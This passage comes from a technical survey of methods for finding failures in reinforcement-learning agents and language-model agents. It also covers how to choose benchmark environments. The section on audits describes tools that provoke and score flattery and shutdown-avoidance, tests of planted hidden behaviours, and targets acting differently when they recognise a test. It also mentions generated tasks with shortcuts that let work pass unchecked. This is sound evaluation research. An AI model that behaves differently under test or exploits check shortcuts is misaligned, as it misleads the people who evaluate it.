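|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Quality-diversity (MAP-Elites) | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| MDPFuzz, guided by reward and novelty | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

MAP-Elites took longer than random testing in three of the four tasks, though the small difference in Lunar Lander could be due to chance. The figures for MDPFuzz overstate its performance because they leave out 2,000 successful tests that the researchers gave it beforehand.

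Differences in how well the reward guides the search to failures explain much of the pattern. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful episode scores exactly 500, so a search for low rewards has no guidance until it finds a failure by chance. The adversary at the crosswalk failed for the same reason. In Lunar Lander, some harmless starts also have low rewards, so the reward guides the search to them too. In Mountain Car, starts with low rewards surround the failures, so the reward guides the search to the failures.

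Lin and colleagues propose Prior Random Testing, which does not use the reward. It begins with a guess about which starting conditions are hardest, such as those with the highest speeds, and otherwise spreads its tests evenly. For each parameter, it looks for the value farthest from any already tested. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and the tests so far used 0.3 and 0.8, it tends to test near 0 before 0.55, because 0 is 0.3 from the nearest test and 0.55 is only 0.25 away. It therefore tends to test the extremes early, though a simple transformation can shift these early tests to another part of the range. Lin and colleagues shifted them to the middle for Mountain Car, but the failures were off-centre, so the method did less well in that environment.

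Time to the first failure is also an unfair measure of quality-diversity search, which aims to collect many failures. MAP-Elites found many by repeatedly mutating the first ones. But it missed a group of failures in Cart Pole, and Lin and colleagues report that more tests were unlikely to reveal them. They plan to study combinations of the two approaches. A tester could use evenly spread tests to find the first failures, then start MAP-Elites from those environments.

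### Counting failure modes

A search may return hundreds of failing environments, many of which may share the same underlying problem. A simple way to estimate the number of different problems is to count the cells that contain a failure. This count depends on the grid, because a finer grid has more cells for the same failures to fill. *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) describes the grid's resolution as an important parameter of the algorithm. The paper also describes the QD-score, which combines the number of filled cells with the quality of their contents, meaning severity in a search for failures. Two searches can be compared on either number only if they use the same grid.

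Adding descriptors makes the problem worse. With ten intervals per descriptor, three descriptors give 1,000 cells and six give a million. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an alternative that divides the space into a chosen number of regions, however many descriptors there are.

Grouping failures by distance avoids the grid, but the tester must choose how close two failures have to be to count as one mode. Suppose an agent fails in five mazes with wall densities of 10, 14, 30, 34 and 80%. Grouping failures that are up to 3 percentage points apart gives five modes, while a limit of 5 points gives three and a limit of 20 gives two. With several parameters, the number of modes also depends on their units, since measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres makes differences in that length weigh a hundred times as much.

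Neither method identifies the causes of failures. An agent that can't turn left may fail at every wall density, so this one weakness could fill ten cells. Two agents may also fail in the same cell for different reasons. One may misread the walls while the other runs out of time. To check whether several failures share a cause, the tester can remove the suspected cause from each environment and run the agent again. If the agent succeeds in all ten cells once the left turns are replaced with right turns, the failures are probably a single failure mode.

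Tests can be widely spread without finding many different kinds of failure. Lin and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of the starting conditions, which is higher when the tests are more dispersed. MAP-Elites scored far below random testing on this measure in all four tasks. However, random tests score well even if they find no failures, and MAP-Elites searches for variety in the agent's behaviour rather than in the starting conditions. A tester should therefore report how many failing environments the search found, how many groups they formed, and which descriptors or distance defined the groups. These counts still leave out any failure modes that the search missed.

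### Keeping the failures relevant

An environment can be a valid member of the family and still be irrelevant. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) gives the example of a car's object detector that fails equally often in snow and in rain. If the car will drive only in a tropical city, its developers can ignore the failures in snow.

The simplest way to exclude unrealistic environments is to put hard limits on the search. Sitorus and colleagues limit how sharply the adversarial ships can turn and require every new waypoint to take them closer to their destinations. They also penalise abrupt changes of direction, with a penalty that grows as the voyage continues. Without such limits, the adversarial ships could chase the ship under test, and testers would learn little about how it handles ordinary traffic.

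Adaptive stress testing uses likelihood instead, but its standard reward treats all failures as equally serious. A tester who also cares about severity can maximise severity + λ log P, where P is the probability of the whole sequence and λ is the weight on plausibility. Suppose a scrape has severity 1 and probability 1 in 10,000, while a head-on collision has severity 10 and probability 1 in 100 million. With λ = 0.5, the collision scores higher, at 0.8 against −3.6 for the scrape. With λ = 2, the scrape scores higher, at −17.4 against −26.8. No single value of λ is correct, because the choice depends on how much the tester cares about rare disasters. The tester can avoid choosing by using log P as a descriptor in a quality-diversity search, which keeps the most severe failure found at each level of plausibility.

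Likelihood terms can also mislead a search if the probability model behind them is wrong. In the drone example, ten gusts in a row have a probability of 1 in ten billion if each gust is independent of the last. But real gusts persist, and if a gust continues to the next step with probability 0.9, the chance of ten in a row from a given step is 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 4%. A search that assumed independent gusts would treat this crash as almost impossible.

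Sometimes no probability model is available. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) had none in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, where an adversary tells the eight cars nearest to a self-driving car to brake, accelerate or change lanes. They asked people to label situations as dangerous or safe, trained a classifier on the labels, and used it to reward the adversary for dangerous situations. When the classifier was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead. In one of their two set-ups, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures was 32%, compared with 21% when the reward was based on distance alone. However, rewarding danger doesn't make the other cars' behaviour more plausible.

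People can also judge relevance after the search, so nobody has to anticipate every irrelevant condition. Sagar and colleagues show the user a summary of the failures and ask which ones matter, and the user needs to give only one to four responses. Testers should still keep a record of the failures they set aside, because the developers of the tropical car may later want to sell it somewhere with snow.

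## Testing language-model agents with a fixed number of trials

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and determines when a task is over. Its environment is usually a scenario, a written task with a starting state. For example, a customer wants to change a flight, and the agent has access to the booking database and the airline's rules. A scenario has attributes, such as whether it involves a payment or an irreversible action, instead of coordinates.

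The language-model agent is already trained, so a trial takes one episode. But outcomes vary between trials of the same scenario because the agent may act differently each time, and so may the second language model that often plays the customer. Each trial also costs money, so a tester who can afford 50 trials has to decide which scenarios to run and which to repeat.

### Predicting success from a task's features

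Before running any trials, the tester can compare a new task with tasks the agent has already attempted. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) did this in *Not a Number*, using results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated 3D arena. They took the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks and noted each reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. They fitted a decision tree to 75% of the results and used it to predict the rest.

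Predictions based on these three features and the agent's identity were wrong 20.6% of the time, compared with 33.6% for predictions based only on each agent's average success rate. The 33.6% appears to come from guessing at random in proportion to that average, which is less accurate than always predicting the agent's more common result. Mean squared error avoids this problem, and it showed a smaller improvement, from 17.6% to 15.4%. The predictions can also help in choosing where to test next. For one agent, the tree predicted almost certain success in some untried combinations of size and distance and a borderline result in others, where a run would be more informative.

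Written tasks have no reward size or distance to measure, so *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics that each rate one demand of a task from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how much material it contains. A language model applies the rubrics, and a 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

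Suppose a model's abilities on four of these scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands far more of the second ability than the model has. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this approach, published in *Nature* in 2026, with methods that extract abilities from test results. Researchers can use rubrics fixed in advance to rate a new task before any system attempts it.

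### Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

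| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Any question from the same task | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Any question from the same benchmark | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

A predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 can still save many trials. Suppose an agent fails 10% of tasks, and the predicted risks for failed and successful tasks follow two bell curves of equal width. If the tester runs only the tenth of tasks with the highest predicted risk, the agent will fail about 32% of them with an AUROC of 0.75 and about 45% with an AUROC of 0.84.

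Prediction accuracy fell most for models trained to reason at length before answering. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think that 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and that too few questions were hard enough to make the strongest models fail. The shortage of hard questions is likely to get worse as models improve.

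These predictions require no trials of the new task, but the model must first answer questions from the collection. Few tasks in the collection require an agent to act over many steps. An agent can understand every part of a task and still forget to save the result, and none of the 18 rubrics is designed to detect this kind of mistake.

### Thompson sampling by hand

Once trials begin, the tester has to choose between rerunning scenarios that have already failed and trying scenarios with few results. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, makes this choice partly at random. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) uses it to look for serious failures. The paper gives each scenario an impact score of 5 if the scenario calls for an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and involves payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks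 something up.

The method describes what the tester knows about a scenario's failure rate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Both start at 1, which makes every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Each round then has three steps:

1. Draw a random failure rate from each scenario's distribution and multiply it by the impact score.
2. Run the scenario with the highest product.
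3. Add 1 to that scenario's α if the agent failed, or 1 to its β if it succeeded.

Here is one round with three scenarios:

| Scenario | Impact | Failures and successes so far | α, β | Mean failure rate | Random draw | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking | 5 | 1 and 3 | 2, 4 | 33% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Correct a name | 3 | 0 and 0 | 1, 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Look up a flight | 1 | 2 and 0 | 3, 1 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.8 |

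The tester runs the name correction. If the agent fails, α rises from 1 to 2 and the mean failure rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it succeeds, β rises from 1 to 2 and the mean falls to 1/3.

The cancellation has the higher product on average (1.67 against 1.5), but the name correction still wins about 46% of rounds because its failure rate is so uncertain. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the draws stay closer to the observed rates, so the search explores less.

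A second version also uses the scenarios' features. After every trial, it fits a logistic regression to all the results so far and predicts a failure rate for every scenario, including those it has never run. It then gives each prediction the weight of two trials. If the predicted rate for an untested scenario is 80%, α starts at 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and β at 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the mean estimated failure rate is 65%.

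### Fifty trials on 70 airline scenarios

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested both versions on 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. They had recorded 824 trials of an agent based on GPT-4o, between 6 and 17 per scenario. They replayed these trials in random order, giving each method the next recorded result for whichever scenario it chose.

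A method's score is the total impact score of the failures it found. The table compares this with the score of an oracle, which has access to every recorded result and selects the highest-impact failures first.

| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (each scenario in turn) | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Highest impact × observed failure rate | 82% | 81% | 83% | almost 100% |
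| Thompson sampling | 82% | 78% | 90% | almost 100% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86% | 80% | 90% | almost 100% |

Adaptive methods have the largest advantage when the tester can run only a few trials. By 700 trials, they have found nearly every recorded failure, but uniform testing has found almost as many. Their advantage comes partly from avoiding the 24 scenarios that never produced a failure. With 50 trials, uniform testing used 34% of them on those scenarios, while Thompson sampling with features used 3%.

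Most of the advantage at 50 trials doesn't require Thompson sampling. The method in the second row usually picks the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, and makes one choice in ten at random. It scored 82%. The features helped at 50 and 100 trials, when many scenarios had few results or none. The random draws helped more at 300, because the simpler method kept exploring at the same rate as results accumulated.

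The agent also failed often in this test, in about 42% of uniformly chosen trials, judging by the reported costs and failures per dollar. If only 2% of scenarios ever produced a failure, as in the maze family, most early trials would succeed and the method would have much less to learn from. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that their results come from a single set of airline scenarios and may not hold elsewhere.

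### When repeated failures count as discoveries

The score counts a failure every time it happens. Suppose an agent always fails to cancel a booking correctly, and cancellation has an impact of 5. Running that scenario 50 times scores 250 points, while finding 40 different failures with an impact of 3 scores 120. In the airline test, the oracle scored 250 at 50 trials, the equivalent of 50 failures with an impact of 5. Some scenarios had up to 17 recorded trials, so these failures could have come from a small number of scenarios.

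The uniform method found about 22 failures in its 50 trials, each in a different scenario because it ran no scenario twice. Thompson sampling with features found about 44, but the score doesn't measure how many scenarios they came from, so this method may have found fewer failing scenarios than uniform testing did. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

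Repeated failures are useful if the tester wants to know how reliably a scenario fails. A tester looking for new problems should count only the first failure in each scenario, or drop a scenario after two or three failures. Features then become more important, because once a scenario has failed, its results are mainly useful for predicting failures in scenarios with similar features.

The impact scores can also hide failures. If the rules wrongly give a scenario an impact of 1, the search will rarely run it. The researchers warn that a scenario with few trials is "unexamined", not safe.

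### Testing an explanation on new tasks

Running a scenario again shows whether it fails reliably, but not why. If an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never delivers the report, the analysis may have been too hard, or the agent may tend to stop before saving its work. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, separate such cases by building new tasks:

1. A language model turns a benchmark task that the agent has failed into a new task, complete with files, a checking program and a reference solution.
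2. The agent attempts the new task. If it fails, a language model reads the record of its actions and proposes an explanation, including the condition that triggered the error.
3. The builder makes "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the setting. For the unsaved report, a sibling might ask for a database query whose result the agent must save in a different format.
4. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether it makes the same error.

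Huang and colleagues classify the error as agent behaviour if there are three or more siblings and it recurs in at least two-thirds of them, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none. They proposed 239 explanations in this experiment and tested 119 before the search budget ran out.

| Result of the sibling tests | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error never recurred | 48 |
| It recurred in fewer than two-thirds of siblings | 26 |
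| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Only 20 of the 94 explanations with enough siblings met the standard for agent behaviour, so a plausible explanation of one failure is weak evidence of a general weakness.

An uncommon error may be a real weakness even if it never recurs. Suppose the agent makes the error in 10% of attempts when the trigger is present. In three attempts at each of three siblings, the chance that it never makes the error is 0.9^9, or 39%.

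Recurrence doesn't prove that the trigger causes the error either. A sibling counts if the error occurs in at least one attempt, so an agent that makes the error in 30% of attempts at every task, with or without the trigger, would meet the standard 73% of the time with three siblings. To test whether the trigger causes the error, the tester also needs tasks without it.

Across 22 combinations of model and harness, the researchers collected 1,244 failures and sorted them into 565 groups with similar causes. They obtained usable descriptions, such as planning an action without carrying it out, for 536 groups. But 361 groups contained a single failure, and sibling tests supported agent behaviour as the cause in only 33. Most of the descriptions are therefore unconfirmed hypotheses about failure modes.

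Two people checked a sample of 30 failures. They accepted the assigned description 90% of the time and rejected a similar description from another group 83% of the time. This is evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but they did not check whether the model correctly identified which errors had recurred.

### Checking generated tasks

A fault in a generated task can look like a failure by the agent. ProbeAgent first checks that the reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. A separate language model then reads the task and its checking program, without permission to change either.

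The two runs led to 349 rejections in 1,451 attempts to build a task, and the reviewing model rejected another 638 candidates that had passed both runs. The most common fault the reviewer reported, in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. Running the reference solution can't reveal a shortcut because the reference solution doesn't take it. In 323 attempts, the checking program did not test what the instructions asked for, and in 255 it enforced a requirement that the instructions left out.

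Some faults got past both checks. Huang and colleagues examined 20 random environments by hand and found faults in six. One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had ambiguous output formats. For example, a checking program might require fields in an order that the instructions didn't specify. Because the sample was small, the true share of faulty environments could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. A tester should therefore read the instructions and the checking program before treating a generated failure as genuine.

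The researchers also looked at nine environments in which every agent had failed. The reference solution passed in all nine, so the tasks were feasible.

### Audits that generate their own scenarios

Programs cannot check for some behaviour, such as an agent flattering a user who holds a false belief or acting to avoid being shut down, because recognising it requires reading the conversation. Anthropic has released two open-source tools that generate such conversations and score them with language models.

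*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes the first, Petri, which uses three models. An auditor model receives written instructions about what to look for and invents a situation. It plays the user and simulates the results of any tools, while the target model responds. A judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, much as Go-Explore returns to earlier situations in a simulator.

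The instructions set the range of the search. Petri 2.0 comes with 181 instructions, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing tools on models with planted behaviours, used 106 instructions from Petri three times each, producing about 318 transcripts per model. A second agent then investigated the 50 transcripts with the highest scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour.

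Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, while the second tool, Bloom, measures a behaviour that the tester has already chosen. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

1. A model studies the tester's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts.
2. It writes scenarios, varying the situation, the simulated user, the target's instructions and the available tools.
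3. An auditor model plays out each scenario until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

The tester also sets how much the scenarios differ. With 50 conversations and a diversity setting of 0.2, Bloom writes ten basic scenarios and four variations of each. This is similar to choosing between more mazes and more seeds.

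Scenarios with average scores near the top or bottom of the scale gave consistent results over five runs each, while those with scores in the middle varied most. Extra trials are therefore most useful for scenarios in the middle. Because the auditor deliberately tries to provoke the behaviour, the final percentage does not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### Checking the judge and the auditor

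To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, then Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes made by these two models, which probably raised both correlations. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. Opus and the human scorers agreed most often on very low and very high scores, and agreement there matters more than agreement in the middle when the result depends on a cut-off.

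A judge can also give different scores to the same transcript. Over five repeats of the scoring, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, so a tester needs to check both consistency and accuracy.

Even an accurate judge can't detect a behaviour that the auditor never provokes, so Gupta and colleagues tested the whole process. They wrote hidden instructions that gave models ten unusual habits, then compared each instructed model with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

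The choice of auditor greatly affected the results. For one planted habit, the average scores of the two versions differed by about six points with most auditors but by only one with GPT-5. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was almost absent. *Audit tools of the trade* also finds that the background material an auditor receives can change what it elicits. The target may also behave differently if it recognises an artificial scenario as a test.

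Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which introduces SimpleAudit, a tool similar to Petri, cites a finding by Petri's developers that absolute scores change with the mix of instructions while relative scores remain informative. It also tested Petri on ordinary models and versions with their safety behaviour removed. Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.99 when the judge and auditor were reliable. The difference between these groups is large, so the result doesn't show that Petri can detect a small one.

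A tester can apply the same kind of check before an audit by instructing a copy of the target to show the behaviour and running the auditor on that copy. If the auditor misses the behaviour in the copy, its failure to find it in the original is not evidence that the behaviour is absent. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because behaviour that comes from explicit instructions may be easier to provoke than behaviour that arose in training.

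## Choosing environments for a benchmark

A failure search looks for environments in which one particular system fails. A benchmark compares algorithms, so its environments should be the same for every algorithm and favour none of them. Using the same environments also makes the comparison more precise, because no algorithm is tested on an easier set by chance.

### Spreading a few environments over a family

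Suppose the designers of a maze benchmark can afford ten mazes, which vary in wall density and distance to the goal.

Uniform sampling means drawing each maze at random from the whole family, with every maze equally likely. An algorithm's average score on the sample is then an unbiased estimate of its average over the family, however irregular the results are. But the sample can miss parts of the range. The chance that none of the ten mazes comes from the densest tenth is 0.9^10, or 35%.

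In stratified sampling, the designers divide the family into groups and draw at random from each. If each group gets draws in proportion to its size, the average stays unbiased and its variance is never higher than with uniform sampling. In the family of 1,000 mazes, 100 runs allow one maze for every combination of density and distance, with the reward noise drawn at random. The block of 20 bad mazes described earlier spans four of these combinations and half the noise levels, so this design misses it with probability 0.5^4, or 6%, compared with 12% for 100 different mazes drawn from the whole family. However, each added parameter multiplies the number of groups.

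A Latin hypercube avoids this by dividing up each parameter separately. To place ten mazes:

1. Divide each parameter's range into ten equal intervals.
2. Shuffle the numbers 1 to 10 to decide which distance interval goes with each density interval.
3. Choose a random point inside each of the ten resulting cells.

One shuffle gives this design:

| Density interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
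|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance interval | 7 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

Exactly one maze now comes from the densest tenth, and exactly one from the tenth with the farthest goals. The design guarantees much less about combinations. If an algorithm fails only when both parameters are in the top 30% of their ranges, a Latin hypercube of ten mazes misses the failure 29% of the time, and ten uniform draws miss it 39% of the time. An unlucky shuffle can also make density and distance rise together, which makes their effects impossible to separate. Designers can guard against this by drawing many shuffles and keeping the one whose points are farthest apart.

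Low-discrepancy sequences place points by a fixed rule that keeps filling the gaps. In the Halton sequence, the densities would be 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, as fractions of the range, and the distances 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and so on. Discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of points in a rectangular region and the region's share of the whole space. With few parameters, the discrepancy of n points shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n for these sequences, compared with 1/√n for random points, but this advantage fades as the number of parameters grows. Designers can also add an eleventh maze without moving the first ten, which a Latin hypercube doesn't allow.

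### Sweeps and covering arrays

In a one-parameter sweep, designers vary one parameter and hold the others fixed. The sweep shows the values of that parameter at which an algorithm fails, but it can miss failures that depend on a combination of parameters. For example, an algorithm that fails only in mazes with both dense walls and a distant goal will pass a sweep of wall density with the goal nearby and a sweep of goal distance with sparse walls.

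Covering arrays are designed to catch such combinations. Suppose a family has ten parameters that can each be off (0) or on (1), such as wind, moving walls and reward noise. Testing every combination takes 2^10 = 1,024 environments. A pairwise covering array includes every combination of values for every pair of parameters at least once. There are 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 in all. The smallest array that covers them has six tests, according to Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. Their construction gives this one:

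| Test | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 | P9 | P10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every parameter is off in test 1. Each parameter is on in three of the other five tests, and the ten ways to choose three tests out of five give each of the ten parameters a different set. Any two sets overlap, so any two parameters are on together in some test. Because the sets differ, each of the two is also on in a test where the other is off. Six random tests would leave about 32 of the 180 combinations uncovered on average.

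The number of tests grows slowly with the number of parameters. Seven tests cover every pair of values for up to 15 parameters, and twelve cover every combination of three values for ten parameters. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that one factor or two interacting factors trigger most software failures, and that it has seen none that needed more than six. Learning algorithms may not follow the same pattern.

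A covering array ensures that the designers run each combination, but they may still miss a failure because a run can succeed by luck. When a test does fail, they need more runs to find out which of its 45 pairs of values is responsible.

Parameters with many levels need far more tests. Covering every pair of levels in the maze family takes at least 100 mazes, one for each combination of density and distance. If the levels run from 0 to 9, setting the noise level to the last digit of density plus distance covers every pair with just 100 mazes. These can still miss the block of bad mazes, which depends on all three parameters.

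### Sweeps in bsuite, generated levels in Procgen

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) presented bsuite, a benchmark built largely from one-parameter sweeps, in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted each experiment to target one key issue, leave out distractions, challenge current agents, show how performance scales, and finish within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

In one memory experiment, an agent sees a signal at the first step and must repeat it at the last. The length of the episode varies from 1 to 100 steps. DQN, which had no memory, learned nothing beyond length 1. A version of A2C with a recurrent network did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance in longer episodes, because training adjusted the network using only 30 steps at a time. Testing at a single length, such as 20 or 50 steps, would have shown whether the agent passed at that length but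 not where it began to fail.

Another experiment, deep sea, has a grid of N rows in which the agent gets the main reward only if it moves right at every step. N varies from 10 to 50, and a random policy succeeds with probability 2^−N. Only Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm designed for efficient exploration, performed well on large grids. Conserva and Rauber later used computation to choose the environments for their own benchmark, so that they varied as much as possible on two measures of hardness.

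Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, instead sampled levels at random from generators. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games. An agent trains on 500 levels of a game, or 200 in the easy mode, and is then tested on levels drawn from the full range. In almost every game, agents did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

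Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as in Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the order became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Researchers still use this protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests on levels from 200 onward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, test agents for the puzzle game Sokoban on two sets of 512 seeds, one with boards like those in training and one with larger boards and a second box. But different seeds can produce the same environment. If a generator can make only 1,000 equally likely mazes and an agent trains on 200 seeds, about 18% of new seeds will produce a maze the agent has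 already trained on. Designers should therefore compare the environments themselves, not their seeds.

Some newer benchmarks give designers more control. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) uses CARL, which exposes the features of each environment as parameters. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) provides a generator whose environments have known optimal solutions, so researchers can compute exact regret.

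### Small subsets that predict the full score

Researchers can use past results to shrink an existing benchmark. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) collected the published scores of 62 algorithms on the 57 standard Atari games. They tried every set of five games and kept the set whose scores best predicted an algorithm's median score over all 57. The predictions are usually within about 10% of the true median, and running the five games takes less than a tenth of the computation of running all 57. Predictions from seven games that the original DQN researchers had picked informally have an error of about 39%, compared with 27% for predictions from the single game Name This Game.

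A subset that predicts the overall score can still miss failures. If two algorithms score the same on the five chosen games but one fails on a sixth, Atari-5 gives them the same score. Aitchison and colleagues use this argument to prove that no subset can always reflect an improvement. Their method also tends to leave out games that require difficult exploration, which matter most in a search for failures. These games predicted the median score poorly because many algorithms did no better on them than random play.

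Recent work on language-model agents has the same tension. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compared ways of shortening eight benchmarks while preserving the agents' ranking. All the methods in the table kept the same number of tasks.

| Tasks kept | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|
| Those that 30–70% of past attempts passed | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
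| Spread across all levels of difficulty | 0.88 |
| Chosen one at a time to predict past scores | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

The hardest tasks are bad for ranking agents because nearly every agent fails them. The best tasks for ranking have a pass rate p near one half, where p(1 − p), also the formula for learnability, is highest. However, on the benchmark with the most agents (101), random tasks did as well as tasks chosen by the rule of keeping pass rates between 30% and 70%. The rule also requires full results from at least five to ten agents, and it failed on a benchmark with only four tasks in that range.

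Predictions of rank lost less accuracy than predictions of score when the agents changed. Between the ordinary test and a test on agents with an unfamiliar harness, the best methods' rank correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.92, while the share of score variation they predicted fell from 90% to 65%. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting ranks from a shortened benchmark rather than absolute scores.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that ranking 24 systems on 40 tasks gave almost exactly the same order as the full set, and that any balanced subset of that size kept most of the order. The benchmark has 28 tasks that at least 95% of the systems passed. These are candidates for replacement because they hardly affect the ranking, but 26 of them concern resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. A rare failure on one of those 26 may matter more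 than several places in the ranking, so developers have a reason to keep running them even if the benchmark drops them.

### Why one algorithm's failures make an unfair test

Designers can make a benchmark harder by filling it with environments from a failure search, but this can distort comparisons between algorithms. Suppose algorithms A, B and C each fail in 50 of 1,000 mazes. All three fail in the same 10 mazes, and each also fails in 40 mazes that the other two solve. The algorithms are equally good, each with a success rate of 95%, but their benchmark scores depend on how the designers choose the mazes.

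| Mazes in the benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The 50 where A fails | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| The 90 where A or B fails | 44% | 44% | 89% |
| The 130 where any of them fails | 62% | 62% | 62% |

In the second row, A looks far worse than B only because the designers searched for A's failures. Searching for the failures of both A and B makes their comparison fair, but then C looks best because nobody searched for its failures. A new algorithm has this advantage on any set of hard environments chosen before it existed.

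Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 language models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. One model at a time served as the adversary. The researchers repeatedly trained simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions they answered correctly. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

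The remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. Every model except the weakest fell several places in the ranking when it served as its own adversary, and none rose. The tested copy and the adversary had trained separately on the task, so sharing an original model was enough to cause the drop.

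Some of the changes in ranking were noise, because every model scored between 35% and 45% and a few questions could move a model several places. But if noise were the only cause, some models would have ranked higher when they were their own adversaries, and none did.

ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model, also shows a milder form of the pattern in the second row of the table, where A scored 0%. In ANLI's last two rounds, most models scored at about chance, but the model the writers had tried to fool scored well below chance.

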